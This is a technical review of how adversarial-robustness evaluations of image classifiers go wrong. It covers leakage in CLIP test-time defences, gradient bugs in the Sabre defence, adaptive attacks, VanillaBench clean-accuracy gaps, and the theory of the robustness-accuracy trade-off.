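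Malik and colleagues looked for this effect by varying $\alpha$ from 0 to 2.4 and the noise scale from 0.03 to 0.28. At $\alpha = 2.4$, reported robust accuracy was 73.5% at 1/255, 81.9% at 4/255, 80.6% at 8/255 and 85.3% at 16/255, with the highest accuracy under the strongest attack. CLIP classified only 66.5% of the clean images correctly, so at least 18.8 points of the 85.3% came from images it had misclassified when clean, which is more than half of its mistakes.

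For every budget, reported accuracy passed CLIP's clean accuracy of 66.5% at an $\alpha$ of about 1.4 to 1.5 and kept rising as $\alpha$ increased. A developer who tuned $\alpha$ on this score would always choose the largest value tried. Malik and colleagues then rescored the same runs, giving credit only for images that CLIP had classified correctly before the attack. No setting can exceed 66.5% under this rule, so the fact that none did gives no further information about the defences.

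The leak is much smaller at DefendCLIP's published settings, where it added 3.7 points at 1/255, 4.5 at 4/255, 2.3 at 8/255 and 0.5 at 16/255. Most of DefendCLIP's reported robustness against this kind of attack therefore remains after rescoring.

The average hides large differences between datasets. The next table compares Brahma and Biswas's published results for ten-step PGD at 4/255 with those from a re-run by Malik and colleagues, who attacked only the images that CLIP classified correctly.

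| Dataset | Undefended CLIP, clean | DefendCLIP, published | DefendCLIP, re-run | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 (objects) | 96.4% | 86.0% | 85.6% | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.1% | 77.8% | 70.1% | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.2% | 45.3% | 34.4% | 10.9 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 42.6% | 37.9% | 19.9% | 18.0 |
| DTD (textures) | 40.6% | 25.5% | 21.9% | 3.7 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 20.1% | 10.0% | 9.2% | 0.8 |

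Malik and colleagues write that the inflation grows with the share of images CLIP misclassifies. The results on STL-10 and EuroSAT fit this pattern, but those on FGVC-Aircraft do not, since CLIP gets four in five images wrong there and the difference is under one point. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and EuroSAT make up about 70% of the total difference over the 12 datasets. The two sets of runs may differ in other ways, since DefendCLIP's clean accuracy on EuroSAT was 31.1% in one and 37.3% in the other. Still, the average difference is 4.3 points, close to the 4.5 that Malik and colleagues measured directly.

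Other defences might leak in the same way. *ATAC* (2025), for example, also moves CLIP's feature along an estimated recovery direction, but Malik and colleagues did not test it for leakage.

### The same images without an attack

Malik and colleagues tested whether accuracy could exceed 66.5% because averaging over noisy copies makes CLIP a better classifier, able to fix some of its own mistakes even without an attack. When they applied the correction to misclassified images that had not been attacked, only a handful became correct at any noise scale. When they attacked the same images first, tens of thousands became correct, reaching about two thirds of all the images CLIP had misclassified at the best noise scale. The images and the correction were the same both times, so the improvement must come from the attack.

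The counts are for DefendCLIP, whose gate normally lets most clean images through uncorrected. If the gate had been on for this control, the count without an attack would have been low for that reason alone. Malik and colleagues describe the images as passing directly through the correction, which suggests that the gate was off.

The control also fills a gap in Malik and colleagues' argument. They call the figures above 66.5% impossible because a defended model cannot do better under attack than on clean data, but 66.5% is the clean accuracy of undefended CLIP. The strict limit is the defended classifier's own clean accuracy, which can be higher. TTE, which combines CLIP's predictions over several altered views of the image, has a clean accuracy of 66.98%. A defence that fixed many of CLIP's mistakes on clean images could score well above 66.5% under attack without any error in the evaluation.

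A defended classifier can get a clean image right in two ways. Either CLIP was right and the correction did no harm, which covers at most 66.5% of images, or CLIP was wrong and the correction fixed the mistake. If the correction fixes $c$ of the $n$ images when nobody has attacked them, then

$$A_{\text{clean}}(d) \;\le\; A_{\text{clean}}(f) + \frac{c}{n}.$$

The control shows that $c$ is a handful out of more than 140,000, so the defended classifier's clean accuracy cannot be noticeably above 66.5%. A robust accuracy of 85.3% also exceeds the strict limit.

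A misclassified picture of a truck still contains some evidence of a truck, and "truck" may have been CLIP's second choice. So the control shows that the attack is necessary, but not how much of the answer comes from the perturbation alone. The random-label test could separate the effect of the perturbation from that of the evidence in the picture.

### When the defence itself spoils clean images

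Applying the strict limit also exposes a problem that rescoring does not fix. AOM's rescored average robust accuracy at 1/255 is 55.86%, higher than its clean accuracy of 50.60%. On CIFAR-10, it scores 83.38% under 100-step PGD at 4/255 but only 55.10% on clean images, so an attacker could cause far more errors by leaving the images unchanged.

AOM misclassifies many clean images that CLIP classified correctly, but it gets some of them right after they are attacked, because its correction then has the attack's effect to reverse. Malik and colleagues select images by whether undefended CLIP classified them correctly, so these images still count as robust. The strict scoring rule, which requires the defended classifier to be right on both the original and the attacked image, would exclude them and limit AOM's score to at most 50.60%.

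The size of this effect may depend on the implementation. Malik and colleagues ran AOM by switching off the gate in DefendCLIP's code. *FPT-Noise* (2025) reports a clean accuracy of 81.42% on CIFAR-10 for a separate reproduction of AOM, 26 points higher than Malik and colleagues' version. Their version's clean accuracy on EuroSAT, which has ten classes, is 6.06%, below the 10% expected by chance, so its robust accuracy there means little.

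DefendCLIP's published results break the strict limit on one dataset, which could have alerted readers to a problem. In Brahma and Biswas's table for 4/255, accuracy on EuroSAT is 37.86% under attack and 31.11% on clean images. (The table lists a gain over CLIP of 49.2 points for this row, which doesn't match, but its overall average is consistent with 37.86%.) The other 14 datasets stay within the limit, and so does the average, which is 48.73% under attack and 60.92% on clean images. Readers can therefore find the violation only by comparing the two accuracies for each dataset separately.

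Malik and colleagues' own defence, ReACT-CLIP, is also more accurate under 100-step PGD than on clean images for six of nine datasets, though never by more than 0.8 points.

### Attackers who know about the defence

The main objection to the rescored figures is that they are still based on attacks designed without regard to the defence. Malik and colleagues computed every attack on undefended CLIP and applied the defence afterwards. They justify this as conventional for such methods and as realistic, since an attacker may have the public model without knowing what a user has added to it. That may be so, but robust accuracy measured this way can be far above the true value.

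ReACT-CLIP's results give reason to suspect a large gap. The method works like DefendCLIP, except that it sets the noise scale for each image, adding more noise to those that seem more strongly attacked, and uses $\alpha = 2$. Its average robust accuracy stays between 58% and 62% at every budget from 1/255 to 32/255. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255 it scores 76.33% under ten-step PGD, about ten points above the best model in the 2021 RobustBench paper, which had the benefit of adversarial training and was tested with AutoAttack.

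Two of the sanity tests in the 2019 checklist also fail. Average accuracy rises with a larger perturbation budget, from 58.47% at 1/255 to 61.04% at 4/255. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 rises with more attack steps, from 78.05% with ten to 84.51% with 100. The attack uses the larger budget and extra steps to fool undefended CLIP, which seems to make the attack easier to detect and reverse.

Malik and colleagues give a similar explanation for the rise between the two smallest budgets. Weak attacks look more like clean images, so the gate misses some of them, about 7% at 1/255. An attacker who knew this could search for perturbations that fool CLIP while keeping the gate's score below its threshold. Even at 1/255, attacks make undefended CLIP misclassify almost all the images it would otherwise get right, so an attacked image that the gate misses is probably misclassified.

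*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) tested nine test-time defences for ordinary image classifiers, using attacks designed to take the defences into account. It found that the papers proposing these defences had all overstated robust accuracy. Four of the defences made the underlying classifier less robust. The nine defences also slowed classification by a factor of 2 to 518.

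Five of the nine defences have CIFAR-10 results for both an attack that ignores the defence and an adaptive attack. The attack budget is 2/255 for closed-loop control and 8/255 for the other four. The last three defences protect classifiers that were already robust.

| Test-time defence | Attack that ignores it | Adaptive attack | Same classifier without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-loop control | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
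| Self-supervised purification | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| AID-purifier | 56.0% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Contrastive reversal | 63.9% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Hedge Defense | 65.9% | 61.0% | 63.0% |

In every row, the defence seems to help until the attack is adapted to it. Closed-loop control is the most similar to AOM, because it also corrects a network's internal features, by adding offsets to them. Its developers had argued that adaptive attacks were infeasible, partly because the gradient of the whole correction process is hard to compute. Croce and colleagues approximated it with the gradient of only the final, corrected pass through the network. With this approximation, the same 20-step PGD cut accuracy from 34.5% to 9.5%, and a stronger version of PGD cut it to 5.6%.

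Hedge Defense and Anti-Adversary, another of the nine, have since served as baselines in papers on CLIP. Anti-Adversary alters the image to make the classifier more confident in whatever it already predicts. This almost never changes the prediction, so it cannot add real robustness, but it flattens the gradients that attacks follow. Its developers reported a robust accuracy of 79.2%. An attack that uses only the predicted labels reduced this to 66.6%, the same as the classifier's score without the defence.

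One result is more encouraging for methods that average over noise. A defence that adds noise to ten copies of the image, cleans each with a generative model and averages the predictions fell from a reported 69.7% to 33.7%. The classifier it protected had no robustness of its own, so much of what remained may be a real gain. However, AOM and DefendCLIP do not clean the copies with a generative model, and they move past the average.

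*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* notes that adaptive attacks can get around test-time defences, and *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) reports that TTC collapses under AutoAttack. Malik and colleagues saw no collapse when they ran AutoAttack on undefended CLIP and added TTC afterwards. TTC kept 32.44% accuracy at 1/255, about the same as under 100-step PGD.

Croce and colleagues also warn against a practice similar to the rescoring, in which evaluators run AutoAttack on a robust classifier and then use the resulting images to test the classifier with a test-time defence added. Most of those images are clean, because AutoAttack by default returns the original image when the classifier already gets it wrong or when the attack fails. One defence, SODEF, had 60.9% robust accuracy when tested this way. When Croce and colleagues perturbed every image, its accuracy fell to 52.2%, below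 the 53.9% of the classifier without SODEF.

Malik and colleagues also do not perturb the images that CLIP misclassifies. This probably does little harm, because PGD succeeds on almost all the other images and the correction rarely fixes CLIP's mistakes on unperturbed images. An evaluator can avoid both errors by attacking every image and applying the strict scoring rule to the defended classifier.

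## The Sabre defence and its impossible accuracy figures

The CLIP defences scored above clean accuracy because they reversed an attack that did not account for them. A programming error can produce the same result. Diallo and Patras (2024) proposed *Sabre*, a defence that cleans each input before a neural network classifies it. An image is a sum of coarse and fine patterns, much as a sound is a sum of low and high tones. Sabre filters these patterns to remove the attack's noise, then reconstructs the input from what remains. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference, accepted the paper in 2023 for its 2024 meeting.

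In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) examined the claim that Sabre cuts the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11%. That would have been a large advance, since the best CIFAR-10 model in the 2021 RobustBench paper lost about 28% of its correct answers to AutoAttack. Carlini first looked for warning signs in the published results, then for their cause in the code.

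### Higher accuracy under three attacks

One warning sign was Sabre's accuracy on Speech Commands, a set of short recordings of single spoken words. Its accuracy was 83.57% without an attack, and 91.21%, 95.40% and 95.68% under three attacks. Leaving the recordings unchanged would have caused more errors than any of these attacks did.

Sabre misclassified 16.43% of the unaltered recordings. If the evaluation used the same recordings throughout, the last attack must have corrected at least $12.11/16.43 = 74\%$ of those mistakes, and more if it also caused new ones. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the 12.11-point gain, because even with only 1,000 recordings, the standard deviation of the clean accuracy would be about 1.2 points.

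A weak attack cannot explain the gain either, because an attack that changes nothing leaves accuracy at 83.57%. Something made the altered recordings easier to classify than the originals. The attack's steps may have gone in the wrong direction, or the classifier may have recovered the label from the perturbation, as the ImageNet networks did in 2016. The clean and attacked figures may also have come from different recordings. The four percentages are not enough to tell which of these happened, but in every case Sabre's true robust accuracy on Speech Commands was at most 83.57%.

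### Why no classifier can beat chance at a budget of 0.5

The other sign was an accuracy of about 92.66% on images perturbed within an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5, roughly 16 times the usual 8/255. The 2019 checklist already included a warning that such a result is impossible, and the proof takes a few lines.

Let every colour value $x_j$ lie between 0 (black) and 1 (full brightness). The attacker chooses the perturbation

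$$\delta_j = 0.5 - x_j, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad |\delta_j| \le 0.5 \quad\text{and}\quad x_j + \delta_j = 0.5.$$

This turns any image into the same uniform grey square, $g$, to which the defended classifier $f$ gives some label $c = f(g)$. Therefore

$$A_{\text{robust}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f(g) = y_i] \;=\; p_c \;\le\; \max_k p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of test images with label $k$. The limit is 10% for ten equally common classes, so an accuracy of 92.66% means that at least 82.66% of the test images had an adversarial example that the attack missed.

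Better filtering cannot get around this limit, because the filter and the reconstruction are both part of $f$ and receive the same grey square whether the original showed a cat or a truck. Randomness does not help either. If the classifier assigns label $k$ to the grey square with probability $r_k$, its expected accuracy on grey squares is $\sum_k p_k r_k$, which is again at most $\max_k p_k$. The argument depends on the brightness scale. If the code first rescales the images to the range −1 to 1, the attacker needs a budget of 1 to reach grey.

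The grey square also works as an attack and needs no gradient. The evaluator has to classify only one image to learn the result for the whole test set. Adding the square to the attacks at a budget of 0.5 would have brought the reported accuracy down to the limit.

The argument rules out almost nothing at ordinary budgets. If two images with different labels differ by at most $2\varepsilon$ in every colour value, both can be changed into the same picture halfway between them, so the classifier can be robust on at most one of the two. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ this applies to every pair of images, but at 8/255 it applies only to pairs that differ by at most 16/255 in every colour value, and few photographs of different things are that similar. Readers could apply the test to Sabre because its evaluation included very large budgets, but the test can't rule out accuracy figures reported only at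 8/255.

### How a filter can mislead an attack

A defence like Sabre puts a filter $s$ in front of a classifier $h$, so that $f(x) = h(s(x))$. To attack the whole system, PGD needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the original image. By the chain rule, this is

$$\nabla_x L = J_s(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_z L(h(z), y), \qquad z = s(x),$$

where the matrix $J_s$ describes how the filter's output changes with its input. Some filters contain steps such as rounding, for which $J_s$ is zero or undefined. The evaluator then has to supply a substitute, and mistakes are easy to make there. If the filter leaves most images almost unchanged, Carlini and colleagues recommend running it exactly when computing the prediction but treating it as if it were absent when computing the gradient.

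Suppose the code returns some vector $v$ in place of the true gradient. To a first approximation, a one-step attack changes the loss by

$$L(x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(v)) - L(x) \;\approx\; \varepsilon \sum_j \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j}\,\mathrm{sign}(v_j).$$

If $v$ is the true gradient, every term is positive or zero and the loss rises as fast as possible. If $v$ is zero, the image doesn't change and accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy. If the signs in $v$ are unrelated to the true ones, the terms mostly cancel and the attack does little more than add random noise. If the signs in $v$ are opposite to the true ones, the loss falls and the attack corrects the classifier's mistakes.

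### Four versions of the code

Carlini traced the signs of gradient masking in the published results to a bug in the original evaluation code. Correcting one line cut Sabre's robust accuracy to 0%. Diallo and Patras then changed the defence and added a component that their paper had not described. The new code contained a second bug, and two more versions followed.

| Version of Sabre | What misled the attack | Result once the attack allowed for it |
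|---|---|---|
| First | A bug in the evaluation code that masked the gradient | 0% robust accuracy |
| Second | Another gradient bug, which came in with the new component | Mixed |
| Third | A further change to the defence that kept the attack from a useful gradient | 0% robust accuracy |
| Fourth | A gradient that pointed the wrong way | 4% accuracy |

Carlini attacked the third version with one line of its code disabled. Attacking an altered copy is fair because an adversarial example counts however the attacker finds it. The attacker can use a wrong gradient, a simplified copy or a lucky guess, as long as the altered image stays within the budget and the complete, unaltered defence misclassifies it.

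The fourth version is the clearest example of a reversed gradient. A standard attack raised accuracy to 100%, correcting every mistake the classifier made on clean images. When Carlini reversed the attack, accuracy fell to 4%. An uninformative gradient would have given similar results in both directions, because steps along random signs are no better or worse than steps against them. Running an attack backwards is thus an easy way to distinguish a reversed gradient from an uninformative one.

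The 4% accuracy is also below the 10% expected by chance. If the perturbation had only destroyed the content of the images, the classifier would still have been right about 10% of the time. The gradient in the fourth version must therefore have carried accurate information about the label, with the sign reversed.

The strength of this evidence depends on the number of test images. With 1,000 images, guessing would average 10% accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.95 percentage points, so 4% would be more than six standard deviations below that average. With 100 images, guessing would produce four or fewer correct answers about 2% of the time.

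*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* reports a separate problem on MNIST, where a Sabre model's clean accuracy had dropped to 10%. An attack could not lower that accuracy if the model gave the same digit for every image, but might bring it to zero if the model gave varied but wrong answers. Neither result would show whether Sabre protects a classifier that can recognize digits.

### The response from Diallo and Patras

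Carlini posted the critique on 6 May 2024 and last revised it on 1 July. It is the only source for how Diallo and Patras responded to the bugs. According to Carlini, they kept changing the defence, which suggests they thought it could be repaired.

There is a reasonable case for trying to repair Sabre. The evaluation bug shows that the published figures are wrong, but it does not show that filtering is a bad idea, and a corrected version might have worked. However, adding a component creates a new defence, so the conference paper's results do not apply to it and it needs a full evaluation of its own. When Carlini evaluated the later versions, the third had no robustness and the fourth had almost none.

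Diallo's website still lists the Sabre paper among recent publications, without a correction or a reply to Carlini. This is weak evidence of what Diallo thinks of the criticism, since researchers seldom post corrections in such lists.

### From a warning sign to its cause

Readers of the Sabre paper could see that 95.68% is more than 83.57%, but they needed the code to find the faulty line. The two limits could not have identified that line, because they apply only to the final accuracy, and many different mistakes can make it too high.

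Working code is often hard to get. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) selected 211 varied defence papers with published code and could reproduce only 46 of them. Most failures came from outdated software libraries and missing instructions, which do not imply that the papers were wrong. But when such a paper contains an accuracy above one of the limits, a reader may have no practical way to find out why. The same researchers count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

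Many flawed evaluations show no such warning sign. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's "ensemble everything everywhere" defence takes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions as input and combines predictions from several network layers using CrossMax. This rule rescales the layers' scores and then takes the third-highest score for each class, so that one or two badly fooled layers cannot determine the prediction. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues tested the defence on 100 images from each of two data sets, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table shows how accuracy fell as they improved the attack.

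| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, computed on a copy with a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients also averaged over the defence's randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and a different loss function | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of two such attacks on each image | 10.9% | 13.6% |

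The AutoAttack result for CIFAR-10, 61.8%, was about 51 points too high, although nothing about it looks wrong. It is 27 points below clean accuracy, a gap typical of good adversarially trained models, and the perturbation budget is far too small for the grey-image argument to apply. The main cause of the error was gradient masking by CrossMax and by the defence's randomness, the same general problem as in the first version of Sabre.

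The predictions had not become random, although the 10.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 happens to be close to chance. The same kind of attack left 13.6% accuracy on CIFAR-100, where chance is 1%, so a small part of the defence's robustness may be real.

An earlier version of the same critique overstated the attack's success. Its code ran several attacks in a row and measured the budget for each from the result of the previous one, so the final perturbations could be ten times larger than allowed. Fort found the bug. Neither limit could have revealed it, because both are upper limits on robust accuracy, and an attack that exceeds its budget makes robust accuracy too low. The corrected evaluation saved the final attacked images to disk, and a separate program then scored them against the original defence and data.

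## Comparing robust models with undefended ones: VanillaBench

A defended model's robust accuracy cannot exceed its clean accuracy, but the defence may have lowered that clean accuracy. Suppose a CIFAR-10 model has 84% clean accuracy and 55% robust accuracy. Both figures look plausible, but a buyer cannot tell from them whether the defence lowered clean accuracy by two points or ten. That requires the clean accuracy of a comparable undefended network, which robustness papers seldom report.

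Niklas Bunzel estimated this cost for 186 defended models in *VanillaBench*, which covers every defended model on RobustBench in four settings. For a defended model $m$ with clean accuracy $a_m$, and an undefended reference with accuracy $r$, the accuracy gap is

$$\Delta_{\text{clean}}(m, r) = a_m - r.$$

A gap of −10 means that the defended model is ten percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than the reference.

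### What each reference holds constant

Bunzel took most references from Papers with Code, a site that collected published results. The best undefended model shows how far the defended model is from the state of the art, but the two may differ in everything except the test images. The median depends on which models the site lists, and the site's ImageNet entries range from 38.1% to 91.0%. The best model up to the defended model's publication year allows for general progress. The fourth reference, an undefended network of the same architecture, comes closest to isolating the effect of the defence.

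The table shows how far the defended models fall below each reference on average, in percentage points. The last column leaves out approximate architecture matches.

| Setting | Models | Best | Median | Best up to that year | Same architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 98 | 12.01 | 11.41 | 11.92 | 7.59 | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 20 | 7.71 | 7.11 | 7.70 | 3.50 | 4.04 |
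| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 38 | 29.47 | 24.34 | 29.40 | 17.47 | 13.96 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 30 | 17.88 | 9.48 | 17.76 | 8.52 | 8.52 |

The year makes almost no difference, because undefended models had nearly reached their best CIFAR accuracy by 2019 and few defended models are older than that. The lists also have only 20 to 22 undefended entries for each CIFAR data set. The best CIFAR-10 accuracy listed for 2018 is 93.57%, although WideResNet-28-10, a standard network from 2016, reaches 96.0%.

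Architecture matters much more. On CIFAR-10 with the $\ell_\infty$ budget, comparing models with the same architecture reduces the gap from 12.0 to 7.6 points, so over a third of the gap to the best model comes from using a weaker architecture.

Bunzel found an architecture match for 184 models, but only 90 of the matches are exact. Robustness researchers often train very large networks, such as WideResNet-70-16 (the numbers give its depth and width), for which nobody has published an undefended accuracy. In those cases Bunzel used a related network. For WideResNet-70-16, this was WideResNet-40-8, whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 (95.34%) is lower than that of WideResNet-28-10 (96.0%).

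In the $\ell_2$ setting, one defended model, a WideResNet-70-16 with 95.74% clean accuracy, appears to beat its undefended counterpart by 0.40 points. That lead depends on the counterpart being a weak stand-in rather than an exact match. Every defended model in that setting with an exact match scores below that match.

The stand-in seems to have caused a larger error on CIFAR-100. The most robust model has 75.13% clean accuracy, and Bunzel puts it 20.21 points below its match, which implies that the match has 95.34%. That figure is WideResNet-40-8's accuracy on CIFAR-10, and it cannot be right for CIFAR-100, where WideResNet-28-10 reaches 80.75% and the best undefended model of any kind reaches 96.08%. Nine of the 38 CIFAR-100 models contain a WideResNet-70-16. If Bunzel compared all nine with 95.34%, using 80.75% instead would reduce the mean gap from 17.5 to about 14.0 points, the same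 as for the exact matches.

Even an exact architecture match controls only for the network's design. About a quarter of the defended CIFAR models used additional training data, and training recipes differ. RobustBench lists an undefended WideResNet-28-10 with 94.78% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 1.2 points below Bunzel's figure for the same architecture. For ImageNet, Bunzel chose reference networks trained with the original recipes instead of later, improved recipes, which makes the gaps smaller. A controlled comparison would require training each network twice on the same data, with and without the defence. Bunzel leaves such standardised evaluations to future work.

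The defended models also vary more than some of the paper's figure captions indicate. In the paper's tables, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 runs from 44.73% to 95.23%, and robust accuracy from 0% to 75.28%. The narrower ranges given earlier, 82% to 94% clean and 27% to 64% robust, come from a caption that these tables contradict.

The models at the bottom of the robust range are failed defences. AutoAttack reduces the accuracy of four of them to below 2%, yet their clean accuracies are between 89% and 94%, higher than the 87.14% of the best-known adversarially trained model of 2018. A defence that does nothing does not lower clean accuracy, so a very small gap in clean accuracy from undefended models can be a reason for suspicion. Removing the four models would lower mean clean accuracy by less than 0.2 points.

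### The share of correct answers that survive an attack

The ratio of robust to clean accuracy, which Kurakin and colleagues used, gives the share of correct answers that a model keeps under attack. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in *VanillaBench* has 93.60% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, so it keeps $75.28/93.60 = 80.4\%$. The ratio doesn't show how much clean accuracy the defence sacrifices, even though it seems to correct for differences in clean accuracy. The next table adds two older models from RobustBench.

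| CIFAR-10 model | Clean | Robust | Share kept | Points below the best undefended model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most robust model in *VanillaBench* | 93.60% | 75.28% | 80.4% | 5.9 |
| TRADES, 2019 | 84.92% | 53.08% | 62.5% | 14.6 |
| Small network with provable robustness, 2020 | 44.73% | 32.64% | 73.0% | 54.8 |

Under attack, the small network keeps a larger share of its correct answers than TRADES does, although it gets about 20 more images in every hundred wrong. It had fewer correct answers to lose, and the classifier that always answers "cat" loses none of its correct answers.

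The small network's robust accuracy is far more certain than that of either other model, an advantage that these columns don't show. Its developers can prove that it classifies 32.24% of the images correctly under any allowed attack, and it classifies 32.64% correctly under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two numbers.

### Current leaders and stronger attacks

The first row of that table is out of date. Its model uses MeanSparse, a component added to a trained network to suppress small variations in its internal features. MeanSparse models were the most robust in all four of Bunzel's settings, where the robust accuracies come from AutoAttack alone. RobustBench now ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy that any evaluation has found, and by that measure MeanSparse models lead in none of the four settings. The figures below are from spring 2026 and combine the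 online leaderboards with the tables that Croce and colleagues publish alongside the benchmark's software.

| Setting | Leading network | Clean | Robust | MeanSparse, AutoAttack | MeanSparse, lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.54% | 84.97% | 87.28% | 84.33% |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
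| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ | Swin-L (MIMIR) | 78.62% | 59.68% | 62.12% | 58.92% |

The lower figures on both CIFAR data sets with the $\ell_\infty$ budget come from AutoAttack's two self-adjusting versions of PGD, combined with an approximate gradient for the added component. Carlini and colleagues recommend a similar approach for filters.

The drops are only two to three points, but they eliminate the improvement. The MeanSparse model for CIFAR-10 adds the component to the current leader, so the component appears to have lowered robust accuracy from 73.71% to 73.10%. Robust accuracy also fell on CIFAR-100, from 42.66% to 42.25%. SODEF, the test-time defence that weakened its classifier in Croce and colleagues' tests, also does so on RobustBench, where robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 64.20% with SODEF and 66.56% without it.

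These corrections do not change Bunzel's accuracy gaps, which depend only on clean images, but they do lower the models' measured robustness. On CIFAR-10, the share of correct answers that the MeanSparse model keeps under attack falls from 80.4% to 78.1%.

### The case that robustness must cost accuracy

Researchers disagree about whether better training could close the gap. The best-known argument that it could not comes from Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They constructed a two-class problem with one strong feature and many weak ones. With labels $y = \pm 1$,

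$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p, \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu y, 1).$$

With $p = 0.95$, $\mu = 0.03$ and $d = 10{,}000$, a single weak feature points to the right class only 51% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 does so 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by up to $\varepsilon = 2\mu = 0.06$ can shift every weak feature from $\mu y$ to $-\mu y$, after which the average is right only 0.1% of the time. The strong feature is always 1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot flip its sign. A classifier that relies on it alone scores 95% with or without the attack, so robustness lowers clean accuracy by about five points.

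No cleverer classifier can escape this. An attacked example from class +1 with a correct strong feature looks exactly like an unaltered example from class −1 with a misleading one. The classifier has to give both the same answer, and the first kind is $p/(1-p) = 19$ times as common. It follows that

$$A_{\text{robust}} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1 - A_{\text{clean}}),$$

so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, a robust classifier can use only features that still predict the label after the perturbation. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) credits Ilyas and colleagues with a related explanation, in which classifiers learn features that really do predict the label but that small perturbations can reverse.

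TRADES, the training method from the 2019 paper by Zhang, Xing and colleagues, treats the conflict as something to manage. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[L(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{\delta \in \Delta} D\big(f(x), f(x+\delta)\big)\Big],$$

where $D$ measures how much the prediction changes under attack. The first term rewards accuracy on clean images and the second rewards stability. A larger $\beta$ is supposed to buy robust accuracy at the expense of clean accuracy.

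### The case from well-separated classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, objected that such arguments need classes that lie very close together or overlap. To check whether real images meet this condition, they found the nearest training image with a different label for each image, measuring distance as the largest difference in any colour value. If two images are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, changing each by at most $\varepsilon$ cannot make them identical.

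| Data set | Usual budget $\varepsilon$ | $2\varepsilon$ | Smallest distance within training set | Smallest distance from test to training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a handful of duplicate or very noisy images. With those removed, the classes are far enough apart in all four data sets.

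Separation guarantees that a perfect classifier exists. Suppose that any two possible images from different classes are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, and let the classifier choose the class of the possible image nearest to its input. An attacked image $x'$ is at most $\varepsilon$ from its original, so it is at most $\varepsilon$ from the correct class. By the triangle inequality, it is more than $2\varepsilon - \varepsilon = \varepsilon$ from every other class. The classifier is therefore right on every image, attacked or not, with no trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

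But building this classifier requires knowing every image that could belong to each class. With a finite training set, it gives each image the label of the nearest training image, and this rule is not guaranteed to work on new images. The measurements also cover only the images in the data sets, so rarer images from different classes could be closer together. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not imply perfect accuracy over all possible images.

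They attribute the gap to current training methods. Their robust networks did much better on training images than on test images, and dropout, a standard technique against overfitting, improved both clean and robust test accuracy. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise to new images, and stresses the amount of training data. On this view, the gap should shrink as data and methods improve.

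### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Newer theory mostly confirms that whether robustness and clean accuracy trade off depends on how the classes meet. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, prove that a trade-off exists for a broad family of two-class problems in which the classes touch. For example, the more likely label in a narrow strip may differ from the one on either side. A classifier can give the strip the same label as its surroundings and get many of its points wrong, or it can switch labels inside the strip and leave points near the edges open to attack. When the strip is very narrow, ignoring it improves robustness but lowers clean accuracy.

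The loss can be modest. In one of their examples, requiring the best possible rate of clean accuracy raises the excess error under attack by a factor of order $n^{1/24}$ for $n$ training examples. Ignoring constants, that factor is about 1.6 for 50,000 examples, the size of CIFAR-10's training set.

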